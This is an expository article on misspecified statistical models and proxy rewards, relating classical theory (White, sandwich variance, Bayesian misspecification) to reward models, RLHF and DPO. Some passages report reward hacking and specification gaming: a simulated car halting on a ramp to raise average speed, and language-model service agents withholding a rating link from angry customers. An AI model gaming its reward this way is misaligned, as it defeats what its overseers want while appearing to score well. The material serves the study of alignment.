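# Proxy objectives and misspecified models in classical statistics, and what applies to AI

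## Misspecified models, proxy objectives and rewards

A statistical model is misspecified when it cannot represent the process that produced the data. A proxy is what people measure when the thing they care about is too slow, too expensive or too vague to measure. Statisticians have studied both for decades, mostly in the context of economic data, surveys and clinical trials. Both are now practical problems in artificial intelligence. Developers train language models to earn high scores, which often come from a second model that is itself a statistical estimate of what people want. Much of the older theory is therefore relevant to AI training, but some of it assumes conditions that the training violates.

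### Models, likelihood and loss

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, each identified by the values of one or more parameters. The usual model for coin tosses has a single parameter p, the chance of heads, and treats the tosses as independent. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability it gives to the observed data. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the likelihood of p is p⁷(1 − p)³, which is about 0.0010 at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of about 0.0022 at p = 0.7. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter value with the highest likelihood, which here is 0.7.

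Suppose that the coin tends to repeat its last result. No value of p describes such a coin, and even ten million tosses will not help, because the family contains only models with independent tosses. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of a book by the econometrician Halbert White, Shalizi calls a family correctly specified if it includes the true data-generating process, and otherwise misspecified to some degree. He grants that some statistician may once have written down a completely correct parametric model of a real problem, but thinks it stupid to assume that this is common. A misspecified family can still give some correct answers. With enough tosses of the repeating coin, the estimate of p approaches the true long-run share of heads, though the model still gets the pattern of streaks wrong.

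Many problems start from a loss function, which assigns a number to each error, such as the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. Expected loss is the average of that number over the distribution that the cases come from. Since nobody knows this distribution, statisticians minimise the average loss over a sample and rely on the sample to resemble future cases. Maximum likelihood is an example of this method, with the negative logarithm of the probability as the loss.

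### Targets, proxies and rewards

The target is the quantity one wants to estimate or improve, and the proxy is the measurable quantity used in its place. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers want to improve users' well-being but optimize clicks or watch time instead. A proxy tends to stop being a good measure of the target once it is optimized, which is popularly known as Goodhart's law.

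In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial which actions earn the most reward, and the reward is a proxy for what the designers want. Reward misspecification occurs when the two differ. Pan and colleagues ran a traffic simulation in which the designers wanted short commutes but the reward was average speed. The trained system controlled a car that had to join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, because merging slowed the many cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped car never completed its trip. A reward can also include the right factors but weight them wrongly, or cover too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways can push congestion into local streets.

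Even a small error in the reward can do harm. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a system that can reach a valuable goal only through an intermediate state, where its reward is −1 per step. After each visit to the goal, the system faces a long wait before it can try again. A designer who knows that the intermediate state leads somewhere good might give it a twentieth of the goal's reward. If the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough, the policy with the highest average reward under the designer's specification stays in the intermediate state forever. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

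Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had language models act as customer service agents, told to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. A model games this task if it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. Every frontier model in the study gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of open models, the version given further reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version it started from. A misspecified reward does not always lead to gaming. The small networks in the traffic simulation had the same faulty reward as the large ones but still merged as intended.

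### Training a language model on preferences

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the standard procedure to statisticians. The procedure starts with a model trained first to predict text and then on example answers written by people. This model is the reference policy, π_ref. A policy is a rule that, given a prompt x, assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y.

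Next, people compare pairs of answers, which is easier than writing an ideal one. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a user asks whether the assistant knows who the South African president is. One model gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other says Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update and advises the user to check a current source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, more cautious and many times longer. The recorded choice does not show which of these differences mattered to the rater.

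To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r(x, y) and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is two points higher wins 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level.

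The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training chooses its parameters to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The Bradley-Terry model can itself be misspecified. In its basic form it assumes, for instance, that all raters share one reward, though some like detail and others want a quick reply.

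In the last step the developers adjust the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, so the penalty gives some protection against errors in the reward. The exact solution is

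π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

If one answer scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of about 7 with β = 1 and about 55 with β = 0.5. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approach this solution in small steps.

The size of a reward gap thus matters as well as its direction, which affects how to define reward misspecification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that it occurs when the proxy fails to preserve the true order of preference. That definition is enough for picking a single best answer. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two rewards that rank every pair alike can still produce different policies under a KL penalty. It is therefore safer to define misspecification more widely, as any difference between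 the proxy and what the designers want.

Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. AI judges can replace the human raters in any of these schemes. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result can replace the reward model.

### An assistant whose rater likes long answers

Answer length is a simple, well-documented example of a proxy feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open questions. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. A model trained with a reward based only on length beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons,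 compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges may also have been biased toward longer answers.

Later findings are more mixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found length-related bias in all five reward models they tested, but in differing directions. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, scored them lower and could rank a short wrong answer above a long right one. AI judges also vary. On pairs in which one answer contained added filler, *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a bias towards the longer answer of +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges showed a length bias below 0.011 on one benchmark, though its authors warn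 against generalising from this result. Some credit for length is justified, because people often rate thorough explanations above brief and vague ones, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes.

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant's answer of ℓ hundred words is worth 4ℓ − ℓ² points to the user. Detail helps up to 200 words, where the value peaks at 4 points. Beyond that, more words lower the value, and an answer of more than 400 words is worse than none. The rater adds one point for every hundred words, so the rater's score is 5ℓ − ℓ². *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a more general form of this reward, a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Here the spurious feature is length, and the rater's score is twice the equally weighted average.

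Three separate errors can make this assistant too wordy. One is measuring the wrong quantity. If the reward model reproduces the rater's scores perfectly at every length, the top score goes to a 250-word answer, which is worth 3.75 points to the user instead of 4. More ratings from the same rater will not recover the lost quarter of a point, because the reward model already matches the rater's scores.

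Another source of error is using the wrong family of models. Suppose the rater now makes no mistakes, but the reward model is a straight line in answer length. A least-squares fit to answers spread evenly between 50 and 150 words rises by 2 points per hundred words and stays within 0.17 of the true value over that range. At 500 words, it predicts about 11, while the true value is −5.

The remaining error is learning from the wrong data distribution. It can occur even with a faultless rater and a reward model that can take any shape, for example if the rater compares only answers of 50 to 150 words. The model can match the truth exactly within that range. Beyond it, a curve that turns down at 200 words and one that keeps rising fit the comparisons equally well, so the data cannot be used to tell which is right.

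People confuse these errors because each produces an assistant that writes too much, but they need different repairs. Measuring the wrong quantity calls for a better rater, using the wrong family calls for a more flexible model, and sampling from the wrong distribution calls for new comparisons of longer answers. The errors also compound. With the same faultless rater, a straight line fitted to answers of 250 to 350 words falls by 2 points per hundred words, so it favors shorter answers, whereas the earlier line favored longer ones. A model with a squared term would recover the true curve from either range, given enough data.

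In preference training, the training itself shifts the distribution, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Lamparth and colleagues show how this shift can hide a failed attempt to remove a bias. They trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open trivia questions, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can be used to distinguish a penalty that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere, so one has to examine the answers that the newly trained policy gives.

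### Four assumptions behind many classical results

Classical results about wrong models and proxies often rest on one or more of the assumptions listed below. The list is an informal way to organise the comparison with AI. Most results also need further conditions, and some still hold when a listed assumption fails.

1. The data distribution does not depend on the fitted answer. An economist who regresses income on schooling does not thereby change who goes to school. A reward model, by contrast, steers the policy towards the answers that it will have to score next. As Liu and colleagues observe, standard ranking models compare a fixed collection of items, while preference training keeps generating new responses.

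2. The candidates are few, and nobody found them by searching for high proxy scores. A trial of three drugs comes close to this. Best-of-n with a large n does not, and neither does training a policy over all possible texts. Once there is a search, the average error over the recorded comparisons matters less than the error at the answer that the search selects.

3. Errors are bounded, light-tailed (extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution) or confined to a minority of the data. The rater's extra credit grows by a point per hundred words without limit, and it is present in every rating. Whether it is light-tailed depends on how often the assistant produces enormous answers.

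4. The thing measured does not alter the measuring. A patient's cholesterol has no influence on the laboratory's equipment. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, note that designers commonly assume the same of an AI system, namely that its actions cannot affect the specification of its task. This is true in a sealed simulation. It can fail in the world, where the reward sits on a computer and the preferences sit in people's heads. The service agent that keeps the rating link from angry customers changes which ratings exist. The wordy assistant would alter its own measurement too if its rater, after months of long answers, came to expect them.

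## What a misspecified model converges to

A maximum likelihood estimate usually converges to a fixed value as data accumulate, even when the model is wrong. That value corresponds to the member of the model family closest to the truth in KL divergence. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credited Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first studying the question, independently, in the 1960s. His paper covered the estimate's limit and sampling error, along with tests for misspecification, in one framework.

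### From the likelihood to the nearest distribution

Suppose that n independent observations come from a density g, and an analyst fits a family of densities f(x | θ) that may not contain g. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that maximises the average log-likelihood,

(1/n) Σ log f(Xᵢ | θ).

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives the limit in a few steps. For any fixed θ, the sum is an average of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value under the true density, E_g[log f(X | θ)]. Adding and subtracting log g(X) gives

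E_g[log f(X | θ)] = E_g[log g(X)] − E_g[log(g(X) / f(X | θ))] = E_g[log g(X)] − KL(g ‖ f_θ).

The term E_g[log g(X)] does not involve θ, so the θ that maximises the expected log-likelihood also minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution g to the model. Statisticians call this θ the pseudo-true parameter, θ*. If the family contains g, θ* is the true parameter.

The average log-likelihood could approach its limit at every θ while its peak stayed away from the limit's peak. To rule this out, the theorem requires a unique minimum and regularity conditions. These conditions typically make the average approach its limit at a similar pace across all values of θ.

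The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, has density λe^(−λx). Its maximum likelihood estimate is one divided by the average wait. Suppose waits for a bus are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes. The estimate then approaches λ* = 0.1. The fitted model has the correct average wait of 10 minutes, but it assigns a probability of about 14% to waits of more than 20 minutes, which never happen. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to raters' choices is the same kind of projection, onto the rewards the network can express.

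### A straight line through a curve

If a regression model assumes normal errors with constant variance, maximising its likelihood is the same as minimising the squared error. The pseudo-true line is then the least-squares line for the whole population. Take a case without any noise, where Y = X² exactly and X is uniform on the interval [a, b]. The best slope is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Let m = (a + b)/2 be the midpoint and write X = m + U, so that U is symmetric around zero. Then

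Y = m² + 2mU + U².

The constant m² has zero covariance with U, and so does U², because E[U³] = 0 for a variable symmetric about zero. Only the middle term, 2mU, contributes, so the covariance is 2m · Var(U) and the slope is 2m = a + b.

| Range of X | Best line | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | x − 1/6 | 0.07 |
| [1, 2] | 3x − 13/6 | 0.07 |
| [0, 2] | 2x − 2/3 | 0.30 |
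| [−1, 1] | 1/3 | 0.30 |

An analyst with data from [0, 1] would report a slope of 1, and a colleague with data from [0, 2] would report 2. Each would be right about their own population, and a million more observations from the same ranges would not make their estimates agree. The same algebra explains why the two lines fitted to the wordy assistant's answers sloped in opposite directions. When the true value is 4ℓ − ℓ², the best slope is 4 − (a + b), so its sign depends on the range of the data.

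*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version for linear regression. Among populations with the same average response at every X, the best slopes can differ if and only if that response is nonlinear. Two studies of the same relationship could therefore use the same variables and model and still estimate different parameters. The paper suggests that this may explain some of the disagreement between studies in meta-analyses. An analyst can easily see that two studies covered different ranges of a single explanatory variable, but with many variables the difference may be undetectable. A narrow range also makes a wrong model look right, as the small errors in the table show.

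A follow-up paper, *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016), turns this into a definition: a parameter is well specified if its value does not depend on where the explanatory variables lie. This condition is weaker than requiring the whole model to be correct. A slope is well specified if the average response is a straight-line function of X, even if the noise is far from normal or grows with X. The condition matters a great deal for reward models because the range of answers shifts during preference training.

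### The sandwich variance

In a finite sample, the estimate θ̂ misses θ* by some random amount. Its size depends on the score s(x), which is the derivative of log f(x | θ) with respect to θ. The scores in the sample sum to zero at θ̂. Expanding that sum around θ* and rearranging gives

√n(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ [(1/√n) Σ s(Xᵢ)] / [−(1/n) Σ s′(Xᵢ)],

where s and its derivative s′ take their values at θ*. The expected score there is zero, because θ* maximises the expected log-likelihood. By the central limit theorem, the numerator approaches a normal distribution with variance V = Var_g[s(X)]. The denominator approaches J = −E_g[s′(X)]. The variance of θ̂ is therefore approximately

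V / (nJ²), or J⁻¹VJ⁻¹ / n when there are several parameters.

J is the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at its peak. A sharper peak makes the estimate more precise. V measures how much the score varies from one observation to the next, and this variation makes the estimate less precise. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, compares V to ham between two pieces of bread, hence the name "sandwich".

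If the model is correct, V equals J, and the formula reduces to the textbook variance 1/(nJ). The proof that V equals J differentiates the identity ∫ f(x | θ) dx = 1 twice, and it works only if the data follow the model's density. When the data follow g instead, V and J generally differ, and White showed that the standard tests based on their equality become invalid. In the bus example, J is 100 and V is about 33, so with 100 recorded waits the textbook standard error of λ̂ is 0.010, but the correct one is 0.0058.

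The textbook formula can also give a standard error that is too small. For 100 points on the curve Y = X² over [0, 1], it gives the slope a standard error of about 0.026, while the sandwich formula gives 0.032. Y contains no noise here, so the slope varies between samples only because the X values land on different parts of the curve. Econometricians often call sandwich errors "heteroskedasticity-consistent" because they allow for noise of uneven size, but Buja and colleagues point out that they also allow for curvature.

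Their real-data example relates the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts to income and land use. For the share of industrial property, the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.59, and the t-statistic falls from 2.8 to 1.5, below the usual threshold for significance. For median income, the standard error falls from 0.19 to 0.11. In theory, the textbook standard error can be too small or too large by any factor.

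Sandwich errors need large samples, can be less precise than textbook errors when the model is correct, and are more sensitive to extreme values. The basic formula also assumes independent observations. If the earlier coin that tends to repeat its last result lands heads half the time overall and repeats four times in five, the sandwich and textbook formulas agree, but both give half the true standard error. Versions of the sandwich for time series and clustered data relax the independence assumption.

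### Freedman's objection and the replies

The sandwich formula describes the uncertainty around θ*, but an analyst may have no use for θ*. The statistician David Freedman made this objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), first published in 2006. He argued that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the correction adds little, but that if the model is badly wrong, the parameter may be meaningless. He doubted that applied workers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter", a line that Buja and colleagues quote.

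The curve Y = X² supports him when X ranges over [−1, 1]. The best-fitting line then has slope zero, and a correctly calculated standard error for that slope would not show that X determines Y completely.

Buja and colleagues answer that flawed models are unavoidable, so their parameters need a useful interpretation. They show that the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of data points, with more weight on pairs that lie far apart. For Y = X² on [a, b], the slope between the points at x and x′ is x + x′, and the weighted average of these slopes is a + b. On [0, 2] every pair slopes upwards, so a slope of 2 is a reasonable summary of the direction and typical steepness. On [−1, 1] the upward and downward slopes cancel out, giving a slope of 0. The reply therefore works for some curves and ranges, and the analyst has to check whether it works for the one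 being studied.

Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, largely accept Freedman's point. They note that even the best linear approximation may be a poor one. But they find cases in randomised experiments where the parameter still has a clear meaning. Suppose a researcher regresses patients' outcomes on a randomly assigned treatment and on age, and fits a straight line for age when its true effect is curved. The coefficient on treatment still approaches the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated patients, because the assignment is independent of age.

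The standard error in such an experiment depends on which variables the researcher regards as random. The treatment is random by design, but the researcher may regard the patients' ages as fixed. Gao and Ding prove that sandwich standard errors are consistent if all explanatory variables are random. If some or all are fixed and the model is wrong, the standard errors are conservative, meaning they tend to be too large. For example, if every repetition of the noiseless curve used the same X values, the estimated slope would never change, yet the sandwich formula would still give 0.032.

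The sandwich formula can understate the standard errors in a popular regression that lets the treatment effect vary with patient characteristics, each measured as a deviation from its sample average. If the characteristics are random, that average has sampling error too, which the formula leaves out.

In 2014, Abadie, Imbens and Zheng proposed changing the target of estimation to the best approximation over the X values in the sample, instead of over the population they came from. They argue that this target is sometimes more interesting, and the estimator's variance around it is generally smaller than the sandwich variance. However, it describes only cases distributed like those in the sample.

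### When a wrong likelihood still recovers the mean

Some wrong models give the right answer to a limited question. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, studied analysts who have the right formula for the average outcome but the wrong distribution around it. They proved a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimated average to be consistent, that is, to approach the truth as data accumulate. The likelihood must belong to a linear exponential family, whose densities have the form

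f(y | m) = exp[A(m) + B(y) + C(m)y],

where m is the mean. This class includes the Poisson distribution, the distribution of a single coin toss, and the normal distribution with a fixed variance. The score with respect to m is A′(m) + C′(m)y. It must average zero when the model is true, which forces A′(m) = −C′(m)m, so the score equals

C′(m)(y − m).

In some models, such as the Poisson, the score (the derivative of the log-likelihood) has an expected value of zero at the true mean, even if the rest of the distribution is wrong. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. If the variance of hospital visits is four times the mean, the model still recovers the average number of visits, but its textbook standard errors are half what they should be. The sandwich formula corrects them.

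A likelihood outside this class can fail to recover the mean even when its formula for the mean is right. The Laplace distribution is symmetric, so its centre is both its mean and its median, but maximum likelihood under this model estimates the median. If the data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the estimate approaches that distribution's median, about 0.69.

The result is useful when an analyst trusts the formula for the average but doubts the rest of the model, which is common with counts and yes-or-no outcomes. It does not help with the straight line through Y = X², because there the formula for the average is wrong.

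### White's test and its blind spots

White's information matrix test uses the equality of V and J to check whether a model is correct. The test computes s² + s′ for each observation at the estimated parameter. In a correct model these values average close to zero, so an average far from zero, relative to its standard error, is evidence of misspecification.

In the exponential model, the average is the sample variance minus the square of the sample mean. For the buses this is about 33 − 100 = −67, and with enough data the test rejects the model. But the test checks only whether the variance equals the square of the mean. If every bus came either immediately or after exactly 20 minutes, with equal probability, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 10. The test would then have no tendency to reject the exponential model, even though the data would look nothing like an exponential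 distribution.

The coin is a more extreme case because s² and s′ cancel exactly for a single toss, whether it lands heads or tails. The test therefore cannot reject the model of independent tosses, however often the coin repeats itself. Detecting the repeats requires a test for dependence. According to Shalizi, White's later book covers many tests for specific violations, including checks for patterns in successive errors.

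Another approach is to compare two estimates that should agree if the model is correct. On the curve Y = X² over [0, 1], a line fitted to the lower half of the data has a slope of 0.5, and one fitted to the upper half has a slope of 1.5. A gap that large would reveal the curvature, and it is a gap in the slope, the quantity the analyst wants to report.

Buja and colleagues propose a version of White's idea that tests each coefficient's standard error separately. In the Los Angeles data, the discrepancy was significant for only one of seven coefficients, the share of industrial property. They also warn that checks based on residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values, lose power as the number of explanatory variables grows, because residuals in large models tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are. Repairing a model after a failed test by choosing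 one that fits the data better can also invalidate the standard errors calculated afterwards from the same data.

### Bayesian inference in a wrong model

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over the parameters and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. If the model is correct, the posterior concentrates on the true parameter under mild conditions. If the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates around the parameters whose distributions have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. When several parameters tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior may never converge, as Berk (1966) showed with a counterexample in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*.

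Suppose an analyst tosses a fair coin but allows only two possibilities, a 25% or a 75% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth, and gives them equal prior weight. After H heads and T tails, the posterior odds in favour of 75% are 3^(H − T). In 10,000 tosses the difference H − T is typically around 100 in one direction or the other, so the analyst will be almost certain of one wrong answer. With enough further tosses the difference changes sign, and the analyst becomes almost certain of the other.

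*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, such as a regression curve of any shape. The posterior again concentrates near the points that minimise KL divergence if the prior puts enough weight near them and the family is not too complex. These two conditions also determine how fast it concentrates.

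The posterior can have the wrong width even when it concentrates in the right place. In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior is approximately normal with the textbook variance, 1/(nJ), but the estimate varies between samples with the sandwich variance, V/(nJ²). If an analyst fits the exponential model to waits whose standard deviation is twice their mean, V is four times J. The posterior is then half as wide as it should be, and a 95% credible interval covers λ* only about 67% of the time. With the evenly spread bus waits, V is smaller than J and the interval is too wide. Szpiro and colleagues devised a Bayesian regression whose uncertainty estimates match the sandwich errors, and applied it to health care costs in Washington State.

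Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen described a more serious failure in 2017. They simulated a regression in which the analyst does not know how many terms to include. About half of the data points were ordinary noisy ones, and the rest sat exactly at zero, where every candidate line fits perfectly. The family of models included the correct formula for the average and was wrong only in assuming noise of constant size. The posterior still favoured models with far too many terms, which predicted poorly.

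This happens because a mixture of wrong models can come closer to the truth than any one of them. In the coin example, an even mixture of the 25% and 75% models gives the correct probability for the next toss, although neither model does. Bayesian updating favours parameters that predict well together, even if they predict poorly individually.

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior, so that each observation counts for less. They choose η from the data by checking how well parameters drawn from the posterior at each stage predict the next observation. In their simulations, this largely removed the excess terms. Down-weighting can also correct an overconfident interval. With one parameter, η = J/V gives the posterior the sandwich variance, so η = 1/4 for the waits with the large standard deviation. With several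 parameters, a single power usually cannot correct all the interval widths at once. A fixed η also leaves the pseudo-true parameter unchanged, because multiplying the log-likelihood by a constant does not move its peak.

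## Reward models and direct preference training as misspecified estimation

A reward model is a maximum likelihood estimate, so White's theorem applies to it with little change. Let p*(y₁, y₂) be the true share of raters who prefer answer y₁ to y₂, and let p_r(y₁, y₂) be the share that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a reward r. If raters compare each pair n(y₁, y₂) times, then with plenty of data the fitted reward minimises

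Σ n(y₁, y₂) · KL(p* ‖ p_r)

over the rewards that the network can express. Each KL divergence here is between two coin tosses, and the derivation is the same as for a density. If some expressible reward reproduces every p*, the sum reaches zero and the fit finds that reward, up to a constant. Otherwise the result depends on the counts n, just as the slope of a line through a curve depends on the range of X.

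A reward model from a restricted family can contradict a preference that all raters share. Suppose the reward is a linear function of answer length, and every rater prefers a 200-word answer to a 250-word one, and either to a 50-word one. If the raters compare all three pairs equally often, the longer answer wins in the two pairs that differ most in length. The fitted line therefore slopes upwards and ranks 250 words above 200. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a general theorem by Ge and colleagues that when rewards are linear in fixed features, minimising the logistic loss, or many other losses, can reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the theorem to richer families. If each answer's score could vary independently, the logistic fit would preserve unanimous preferences.

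### Direct preference optimisation as a projection

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

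The last term cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the raters' choices by maximum likelihood. Every policy has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref).

This derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over texts. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so its implicit rewards are a small subset of all rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO picks the implicit reward that minimises the weighted sum above. If the true reward is in the subset, DPO finds the policy that solves the KL-penalised problem. Otherwise, the policy it finds depends on how often the raters compared each pair.

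Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Subtracting 1 from the true rewards gives 1, 2 and 0, and no value of θ matches them.

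Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 has a reward one point higher, so raters choose it 73% of the time, and DPO reproduces this share by setting βθ close to 1. With β = 1, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Response 2, the best one, loses most of its probability because the parameter that raises response 1 also lowers response 2. The average reward falls to about 1.85, even though the data are unlimited and the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

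| Training (β = 1) | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only 1 against 3 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, only 1 against 2 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| DPO, only 2 against 3 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 |
| Two-stage, accurate rewards | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

Comparing only responses 2 and 3 gives the highest average reward, but it also moves the policy further from its starting point, and the added KL penalty outweighs the gain. After subtracting the penalty, it scores 2.09, against 2.15 for two-stage training. A larger β reduces the harm from the unlucky mix but doesn't remove it. At β = 10, the average reward is 1.97. The starting policy produces all three responses equally often, so missing responses are not the cause either.

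Two-stage training avoids this failure because it fits the reward before it chooses the policy. A reward model can give the three responses independent scores, even if the policy has only one parameter. If those scores are accurate, the second stage cannot reduce the average reward in any policy class. The reference policy is always available at zero penalty, so the policy with the best penalised score must earn at least as much reward. But a reward model can also be misspecified, like the straight line in length, and then this guarantee no longer holds.

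### The AuxDPO repair

Near θ = 0, a small change in θ shifts probability between responses 1 and 2 and barely changes the probability of response 3. The best small change therefore depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses 1 and 2, so adding the same amount to both rewards does not affect it. Gopalan and colleagues use this fact in their fix, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable corrections to the implicit rewards, but only in directions that would not change the policy.

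In the example, the implicit rewards become βθ + d, −βθ + d and 0. They match the true values of 1, 2 and 0 exactly when d = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. The policy now moves towards the best response for any mix of comparisons that links all three responses. With β = 1, the average reward is 2.20, which is lower than the two-stage result because the correction relies on an approximation around the reference policy. This approximation improves as β grows.

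For a language model, AuxDPO learns a correction for each answer in every training pair, and a penalty keeps these corrections close to the permitted directions. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro and tested on the rest, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also beat DPO and two of its variants in all but one case in a wider comparison of chosen and rejected answers, which covered three models and four tests for each.

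AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable. This fits the explanation, because such policies can express fewer rewards. However, the largest model had eight billion parameters, and the language-model tests did not include two-stage training. In a review of this and related work, Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to capture the preferences, and that an explicit reward model can be better when data are limited or misspecification is a concern.

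### One reward for people who disagree

A network that can give every answer its own score is still misspecified if the raters disagree about those scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the raters but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They prove that with hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating a randomly drawn rival.

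The proof is short. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)])) = average over z of p*(y, z),

where z is the rival answer. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every answer, so a higher count means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was correct. The ranking result holds without that assumption.

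*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Counting wins over all pairs, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley-Terry fit gives red a reward of 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24, so a policy that maximised this reward would always choose red. But a majority of three to two prefers blue to each of the other colours. The fitted model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but the true share is 40%.

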